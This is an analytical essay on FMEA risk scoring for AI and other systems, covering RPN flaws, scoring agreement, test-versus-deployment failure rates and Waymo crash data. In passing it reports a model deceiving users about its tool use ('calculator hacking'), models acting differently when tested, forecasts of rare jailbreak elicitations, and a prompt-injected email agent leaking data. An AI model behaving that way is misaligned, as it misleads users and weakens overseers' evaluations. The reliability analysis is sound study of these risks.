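The 19.5 percent is not the software's own miss rate, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Let s be the share of cancers that the software sends to two radiologists, who detect a share d₂ of them. A single radiologist detects a share d₁ of the rest. The share of all cancers detected is then

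s × d₂ + (1 − s) × d₁

Very different software could produce the same total. With invented values of s = 0.9, d₂ = 0.85 and d₁ = 0.4, the total is 80.5 percent. It is also 80.5 percent with s = 0.7, d₂ = 0.85 and d₁ = 0.7, although this software sends three times as many cancers to a single reader. An analyst also could not calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying separate rates for the software and the radiologists, because both may overlook the same faint tumors, just as different language models share errors.

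The denominator is also incomplete, because it includes a missed cancer only if someone finds it later, usually as an interval cancer. If the missed cancers are the interval cancers, the figures work out to about 7.9 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the group without AI. Random assignment should have made the true rates similar, so unless the difference is due to chance, the group without AI probably had more cancers still undetected. Its real miss rate may therefore have been higher than 26.2 percent.

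The 19.5 percent belongs in an FMEA row such as "screening misses a cancer", for this software, this rule for choosing one or two readers, and these radiologists. A hospital can't copy it into the row "software gives a cancer a low risk score", which requires comparing the software's scores with later diagnoses. If the hospital's radiologists began to read low-scoring mammograms less carefully, the screening program would miss more cancers even though the software's error rate stayed the same.

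## Whether severity, occurrence and detection scores can be multiplied and trusted

A team usually ranks every row for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number (RPN), and deals with the highest RPNs first. This makes sense only if ranks can be multiplied and another team would choose similar ranks. Both assumptions are doubtful, even for processes without software.

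### Why the product misleads

Ranks put failures in order but don't measure how much they differ. A failure with severity 8 is worse than one with severity 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, calls the RPN "seriously flawed" for this and several related reasons. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains these reasons in detail.

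The 1,000 possible combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ranks give only 120 different risk priority numbers (RPNs). An RPN of 60 can arise in 24 ways, so a deadly failure and a trivial one can both score 60. Raising a rank by one also has uneven effects. Ranks of 3, 8 and 8 give an RPN of 192, as do ranks of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity by one adds 64 in the first case and only 24 in the second.

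Occurrence ranks cause a further problem because one step often stands for a tenfold change in frequency. If engineers prevent nine out of ten failures of some kind and the occurrence rank drops from 5 to 4, the RPN falls by only a fifth. The same improvement would halve the RPN if it took the rank from 2 to 1.

If each step on all three scales stood for a factor of ten, the ranks would act as exponents, so the team should add them instead of multiplying them. For example, suppose a compressor's air tank could burst (S = 10, O = 2, D = 2) or its hose could leak and waste electricity (S = 4, O = 5, D = 5). The RPNs are 40 and 100, so the team would start with the hose. But both sets of ranks add up to 14, so the two risks would be equal on such scales.

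Real scales are less regular, so the team needs actual probabilities and costs instead of scores. Let p be the probability of the failure per compressor per year, u the probability that nobody notices it in time, and c the cost if nobody does. The expected loss per compressor per year is p × u × c.

| | Tank bursts | Hose leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks (S, O, D) | 10, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 5 |
| RPN | 40 | 100 |
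| Probability per year, p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability that nobody notices in time, u | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost, c | $20 million | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 | $5 |

With these values, the tank is the bigger risk by a factor of four. But another team might give severity 4 to a leak that costs $10,000. The hose's expected loss would then be $50, making it the bigger risk. The ranks are the same in both cases, so no formula based on the ranks alone can order the risks correctly in both.

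The military's criticality number avoids this problem because its terms are quantities, not ranks, although some of them are guesses.

### Two hospital teams and the same antibiotics

The best-known test of whether teams agree took place at two hospitals in one English health service trust. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited two teams of seven to analyze the same process, giving adult patients vancomycin or gentamicin by drip. Doctors have to monitor the blood levels of these antibiotics. Each team included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and had four 90-minute meetings. Shebl gave both teams the same start and end points for the process.

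The teams drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, and the teams gave none of them the same RPN. The second team's RPNs for those 17 added up to 4,518, nearly four times the first team's 1,165. The table shows five of the 17.

| Failure | RPN, first team | RPN, second team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
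| Drug out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Drug given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Nobody checks the blood results | 168 | 280 |

The two teams agreed only partly on the order of the failures, which a team could still get right even if it scored everything four times too high. The rank correlation between their RPNs for the 17 shared failures works out to about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Their lists of the five most urgent failures did not overlap. The first team's list consisted of prescribing and monitoring failures, while three of the failures on the second team's list concerned giving the drug. Severity and detection scores differed significantly between the teams, and the difference in occurrence scores narrowly missed significance.

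The small overlap also suggests that both teams missed many failures. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 percent. If it found the same share of all possible failures, its own 50 would imply a total of about 147, including about 64 that neither team found. The true total is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the same obvious failures.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the tables with three years of the trust's incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds the teams hadn't listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The teams also gave much higher occurrence scores than the reports suggested. That isn't strong evidence against the scores, because staff report few of their errors (only 1 percent of prescribing errors in one study). But underreporting can't explain why the tables lacked these kinds of failure, since the omitted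 doses did happen.

Two teams are too few to show how much disagreement is typical. The first team had a laboratory manager and the second had four pharmacists, which may explain some of the differences. Results from radiotherapy are more encouraging. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, two groups with different amounts of training scored the same failure modes, and only 5 percent of the RPNs differed significantly. But these groups didn't have to find the failures themselves, and a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large when there are few raters. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual RPNs in one group ranged from 1 to 320, while the averages across its raters ranged from 2 to 207.

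Averaging hides such disagreements without resolving them. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) compared averaged scores with scores that a team agreed on through discussion, and found that the two procedures prioritized failures differently. Ashley and Armitage favor discussion because it makes people explain their reasons.

### Agreement about AI systems

No one seems to have repeated Shebl's experiment by having two teams score the same AI component. There is some evidence on how well people agree about the severity of an AI system's failures, and most of it suggests they agree poorly.

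*Farsight* (2024) studied a tool that helps developers anticipate harms from AI applications. Seven raters scored the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms on four-point scales, with three raters for each harm. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

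Even experts can give unreliable scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. The reliability of a single expert's rating of potential harm was 0.186, meaning less than a fifth of the variation reflected real differences between the responses. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised the reliability only to 0.406. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and their disagreement came from different clinical philosophies, so defining the ranks more clearly might not remove it.

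Agreement was better on a narrower task. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Language models and a physician independently graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral, using a written rubric. They agreed on 14, with a weighted kappa of 0.63, and never differed by more than one grade. The physician gave lower grades to four of the seven facts the models called critical. The physician also wrote the rubric, so others might agree with the models less often.

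Judging whether one fact matters to one patient is much easier than choosing a severity rank for "model gives bad advice". A team can therefore expect better agreement if it splits a broad failure mode into specific ones and defines each rank in writing, as the ML FMEA does for its scales.

### Language models as scorers

Some engineers now ask language models to fill in FMEA tables. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) did this for the Radiation Planning Assistant, which plans radiotherapy automatically. Four models suggested 190 failure modes. The team removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and failures that earlier analyses had found, leaving 79 new ones. The models and the human experts scored these separately.

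| Average score | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers kept the version with the highest RPN when several models suggested the same failure with different scores. The experts also had at least three years' experience with the system and probably knew of safeguards that the models had no information about. The averages don't show whether the models and the experts ranked the failures in a similar order.

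A team can't just scale the models' scores down, because in other settings the models score risks too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior cybersecurity experts and found that the models consistently rated the risks lower than the experts did, although both sets of ratings followed broadly similar trends.

*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports better results for diagrams of car systems. The models' scores were 70 to 90 percent accurate when measured against those of experienced safety engineers. If that applies to each score separately and the errors are independent, all three scores in a table row would be right 34 to 73 percent of the time. The models also couldn't reliably come up with new ways of detecting failures.

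All three studies use the experts' scores as the standard. Given how much Shebl's teams differed, a model that disagrees with one group of experts might agree with another. Comparing the models' occurrence scores with counted failures would be a better test. For now, language models seem more useful for suggesting rows than for scoring them. In Nair and colleagues' study, the models suggested the three highest-ranked failures, all of which involved people neglecting or misassigning checks.

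### Repairs to the scoring

In 2019, the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, dropped the RPN from their joint handbook. Teams using the handbook instead look up each combination of ranks in tables that give an *action priority* of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. The burst tank and the leaking hose both have low priority in the table for product designs. If the tank's occurrence rank rose from 2 to 4, its RPN would be 80, still below the hose's 100, but its action priority would be high.

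The tables remove the multiplication and stop common minor failures from outranking likely catastrophic ones. They don't make the ranks themselves more reliable, so two teams that disagree about severity can still reach different priorities. In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, Franceschini and Galetto (2001) had already proposed a way to combine qualitative ratings without converting them into numbers, but their method doesn't make the ratings more reliable either.

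Another option is to decide by severity first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system of AI agents that checks accounting documents. Monitoring programs flag possible problems, and fixed rules sort them into the military's four severity levels. People must review anything catastrophic or critical, while the rest goes to sampling or automatic tracking. In 220 test runs on synthetic documents, the rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. This saves reviewers much work, but they still need another basis for choosing among the 243.

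Expected loss solves the most problems because it ranks failures, shows how far apart they are, and can be compared with the price of a remedy. If the expected loss from a tank bursting is $20 per compressor per year, a valve that prevents it is worth buying at $10. An RPN of 40 doesn't help with that decision. A company that doesn't want to put a price on a death can compare p × u among failures of equal severity.

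The numbers are hard to find. Shebl and colleagues consider it impractical to collect objective data on every failure in a hospital process. The compressor company has a similar problem with its tank. If it has seen no bursts in 30,000 compressor-years, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below 1 in 10,000, which puts the expected loss below $200. That range is wide, but the company can at least see how uncertain its estimate is.

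### What a detection score means when wrong answers look right

When a pressure sensor's resistor burns out, the signal disappears and someone can notice, but an image classifier that misreads an oil gauge outputs "normal" in the same form as when it is right. The detection score for a learned component therefore has to stand for u, the probability that a particular set of checks fails to catch a wrong answer before it does harm, which depends on the checks as well as the model.

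Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions from mechanics about torque settings, and 20 answers are wrong. A checking program flags 15 of the wrong answers and 98 of the 980 right ones. If the mechanics look up every flagged answer in the manual, five errors get through, so u, the share of wrong answers that get through, is 0.25. However, 87 percent of the flags are false alarms, so the mechanics may lose patience. If they look up only half the flagged answers, about 12 or 13 errors get through and u rises to about 0.63, although neither the model nor the checking program has changed.

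On the hospital scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, anything above 20 percent has a detection rank of 10, so both of these values would get a 10, as would having no check at all. The company could reduce harmful errors from 20 to 5 per 1,000 answers without changing the RPN. It would do better to record u itself, with its uncertainty. Based on 20 wrong answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for a u of 0.25 runs from about 0.09 to 0.49. The more accurate the model, the more questions testers need to ask to collect enough wrong answers.

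Testers can save time by planting errors, but monitors may miss them. When Boston and colleagues put known errors into some of their documents, their monitors' output looked the same as for clean documents because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the planted errors. For those errors, u was close to 1. The researchers' scoring replaces detection with exposure, meaning how widely a failure's effects spread, so it has no column for errors that monitors miss. The severity rules also can't refer a problem to people if nothing has flagged it.

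The answer also depends on the kind of error. A mechanic can check an invented torque setting against the manual, but if a summary of a maintenance log omits a leak, nothing in the summary looks wrong. Language models that check other models' work also have trouble noticing omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI clinical notes. False statements and omissions therefore need separate rows, each with its own u.

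Human checks can weaken as people come to trust a system. The highest-ranked failure in Nair and colleagues' study, with an RPN of 360 and a detection rank of 9, was that users skip their own checks because they assume the software has already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa said that their medical physicists and oncologists review every plan, but agreed that assuming the software has done the checks could make staff complacent. A hospital that measures u when it installs such a system would need to measure u again once staff are used to the system.

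## Whether a failure rate measured in tests holds in use

An analyst who replaces a rank with a failure rate measured in tests still has to show that the rate will hold for the customer. It may not hold if the customer's inputs differ from the test inputs, the worst failures were too rare to appear in the test, someone provokes failures on purpose, or the developer has changed the model since the test.

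### When the mix of inputs changes

In the invented test of a pedestrian classifier, it missed three people in 6,000 night encounters, a rate of 5×10⁻⁴. Suppose its true miss rate is 2×10⁻⁴ on dry nights and 3.2×10⁻³ in rain, and that it rained in one test encounter in ten. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.0032 = 0.0005

In a city where it rains in four encounters out of ten, the same classifier has a miss rate of

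0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.4 × 0.0032 = 0.0014

This is nearly three times the measured rate and above the testers' 95 percent upper bound of 0.0013. The bound accounts for chance variation in the sample of encounters, but not for a customer who has different kinds of encounters. Testers who know the separate rates for dry and wet nights can recalculate the total for any city by changing the weights, but they can't do this for snow if it never snowed during the test.

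OpenAI has tested how well such predictions work for a chatbot (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with one version of the model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the next version write the reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new version.

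Over three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones, which is less than one rank on an occurrence scale where each rank is a tenfold change. The worst prediction for the latest release, GPT-5.4, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

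Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so that the inputs matched. Most of the largest errors remained, so a change in what users asked was not the main reason for them. The researchers attribute these errors to differences between the test setup and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Even estimates from public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. But all these conversations were ordinary chat, and the researchers warn that the results don't show what would happen if a model gained substantially new abilities or tools.

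A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. In a billion real conversations, it would happen about 100 times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as a range in which plain sampling is computationally infeasible. This fits the testing bound, under which about 3/p trials without a failure are needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p.

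Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still have a small chance of answering it. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*, p. They can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times. They can calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

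They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of S is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n questions in use, the highest score should be near the level that only one question in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

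ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The minus sign before b in the paper looks like an error because it doesn't follow from the line above. The slope a is negative, so the forecast score rises with n.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest question (one in n = 1,000) has a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁴, and the tenth riskiest (one in n = 100) has p = 10⁻⁶. On a line through these two points, every tenfold increase in n divides the exponent of p by 1.5.

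| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | Forecast |

Testers who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 questions is about one harmful answer in every 60 attempts.

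To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low in 72 percent.

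The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. So the forecasts are usually roughly right but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones will be very wrong.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers to 10,000 questions and looked for a keyword that would make the answer useful. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. In another test, which used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the forecast probabilities were off by an average of 0.05.

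Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond 1,000 times the number of questions in the test, whereas popular models receive billions of questions. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a small change in the mix of inputs can ruin a forecast of rare failures, even if it hardly affects the average error rate. They prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in their rarest, riskiest cases. A test can also miss such cases by chance. If only 0.32 percent of prompts are attacks of a particularly effective kind, a test of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none. The ten highest scores then all come from milder prompts, and no way of fitting a line to them can predict the attacks,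 because the data contain no information about them.

They then tried the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, measuring risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These tests used 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as Jones and colleagues' smallest test. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as the length of the reply, most of the forecasts were too high.

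Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the forecast fits. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. In the first runs on real prompts, however, the training made the models answer ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version avoided this and still reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

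*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each. It uses 30 percent of them to predict the worst of the remaining 70 percent. This is a much smaller extrapolation than from a laboratory test to worldwide use.

Testers can also search for rare failures step by step instead of extrapolating. They draw random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the worst behavior, create variations of those, and again keep the worst 10%. After three rounds, they reach behavior that one random prompt in 1,000 would produce, without running thousands of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies. It covers 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an estimate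 took as few as 200 prompts.

The probability applies only to the prompts from which the search starts. Eshra and colleagues generate these prompts by converting random numbers into tokens using a second language model. When they changed that model, the probabilities changed substantially. They describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behavior.

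### When someone is looking for the failure

The probability of failure on demand is an average of p(x), the probability of failure on input x, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. An attacker instead looks for an input with a high p(x), however rare that input is in ordinary use, and can try it repeatedly. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of making a model reveal a password, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

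No test can supply the missing weights, because attackers choose inputs in response to what the developer does. If the developer blocks one trick, attackers move to another. If someone publishes a successful prompt, a failure that had never happened can become common within a day. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt and that each sends independent questions of the same kind. An attacker who learns from refusals should do at least as well, so the forecast is at best a lower bound on the danger from a determined attacker.

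Developers search for successful attacks, a practice called *red teaming*, and often report the share that works. As Eshra and colleagues point out, this shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail. A rate of 3 percent on a library of 1,000 attacks is the share of those attacks that worked, not the probability of failure in use. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to matter and still miss others because it was aimed at the wrong place.

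Williams and colleagues found evidence that failure rates measured in tests predict ordinary use poorly. They looked at kinds of misbehavior whose actual rate changed by at least half between releases of OpenAI's models. Results on a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time.

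An analyst can still fill in most of the row for a provoked failure. The military handbook's rule for software, which assigns a probability of 1 unless an analysis justifies less, works well here. The analyst assumes that the attack succeeds and asks what else would have to go wrong for it to do harm. If an independent program checks every payment that an AI agent makes, for instance, the attacker has to defeat that program too. But the analyst should not give that program a random failure rate either, because the same attacker will look for its weaknesses.

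### When the model or its tools change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues write that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, tools or reference documents change. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A company could introduce this failure by adding old manuals to the reference documents, without changing the model.

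Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the actual rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior OpenAI measured changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The other nine changed less, and assuming that every rate would stay the same was a strong baseline overall. Simulating the new version did better mainly where rates had changed, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. Records of earlier versions also can't include a rate for a new kind of misbehavior, such as calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The old record is often a decent guide, but the analyst doesn't know beforehand which rows it will fail for.

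Even after a long history of steady improvement, a failure rate measured in tests may not hold in use. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. These models have the same weakness here as for ordinary software, because the latest change may be worse than the earlier ones. According to the paper, the predictions would not reflect this until the next failure.

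Developers can remeasure the rate of a frequent failure after each update. If a classifier misreads 1 percent of pictures, 1,000 new pictures should produce about 10 errors, and an update that doubled the rate would produce about 20. For a failure that happens once in a million demands, the same comparison takes ten million demands, and the developer may have released another version before the test ends.

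### Disengagements on California roads

Pan and colleagues' analysis of 479 disengagements by self-driving test cars shows that it can be hard to tell whether a failure rate is changing. California requires companies to report these events with each car's monthly mileage. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), either the car's system or the test driver can start a disengagement, so the count depends partly on how cautious the drivers are.

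Because more driving produces more disengagements, Pan and colleagues model the expected number for each company in month t as

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β is the monthly trend. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 2 percent a month.

To judge whether such a trend is real, an analyst needs to know how much monthly counts vary by chance. If disengagements are independent and the rate follows the formula, the counts have a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the mean. Under these assumptions, the standard error of Waymo's trend was 0.011. The trend was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

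Waymo's monthly counts varied more than a Poisson distribution would predict. Pan and colleagues took the squared difference between the actual and expected count in each month, divided it by the expected count, and averaged the results with a correction for the number of fitted parameters. The average should be about 1 for Poisson counts, but for Waymo it was 2.03. This *overdispersion* means the data contain less information than the same number of events would under a Poisson distribution. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 to account for this raises it to 0.016, so the trend is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 percent a month to a rise of 1 percent.

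After the same correction, two other companies showed clear improvements. Cruise's rate fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 percent, while Zoox's showed no clear trend. These falls could have other explanations, such as easier routes or more relaxed test drivers.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra variation may come from clusters of events or from changes in the fleet and its routes. If so, overdispersion is a sign that conditions were not constant. An analyst who fills in an occurrence column from monthly records should calculate this ratio before stating a confidence interval, because ignoring overdispersion would make the interval too narrow.

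### Crashes without a human driver

Waymo's robotaxis have the largest field record of any system that depends on learned components. Waymo reports that by June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, regardless of fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
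|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison group is passenger vehicles in police crash records from the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these records by the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but doesn't adjust the other two rows this way.

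The serious-injury rate is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The 95 percent confidence interval for three crashes is wide, from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, but even its upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate.

An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, also favors Waymo, though by less. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. That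 is 68 percent lower overall, but the difference ranged from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits of the IIHS comparison. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the period studied, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, restricts the results to the vehicles studied.

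Whether these rates would hold in another city depends on how similar it is. Waymo's injury rate varied fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, although the human rate was more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. This is some evidence that Waymo's rate would hold in similar cities. But none of Waymo's cities has much snow, so the record is no basis for estimating the rate in a Minneapolis winter.

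The total also combines many versions of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) assigns 648 Waymo crashes, most of them presumably minor, to three versions in only eleven months. An analyst who counted only the current version's miles would still have many minor crashes, but perhaps no serious ones.

The same paper had to estimate how far the cars drove in each city. Its figures give 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin, but the Austin rate is probably too high. The paper divided the recent mileage among the cities according to their shares of all miles up to the end of 2025. Austin's service was newer and growing faster than the others, so its share of recent miles must have been larger than the paper assumed. Underestimating the mileage makes the crash rate too high, even if the crash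 count is exact.

### Which rates an analyst can defend

A failure rate measured in tests is defensible if the failure is frequent enough to count, the conditions and the system stay the same, and nobody is trying to cause the failure. For example, an image classifier may misread a compressor's oil gauge through steam. Testers can count its errors on pictures taken at the plant where it will work. The camera and the gauge stay in place, and nobody gains from a wrong reading. If the company installs a new version or moves the camera, it can repeat the test in a few days, and regular spot checks would reveal a gradual change.

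An AI agent that reads incoming email might send out private data because a message instructs it to. The company may have seen no such leak in a million emails. That record shows ordinary correspondents don't cause leaks, but it gives no leak rate for messages written to cause one. The analyst should leave the occurrence score blank, rate the severity, and record what would stop the data from leaving if the agent obeyed.
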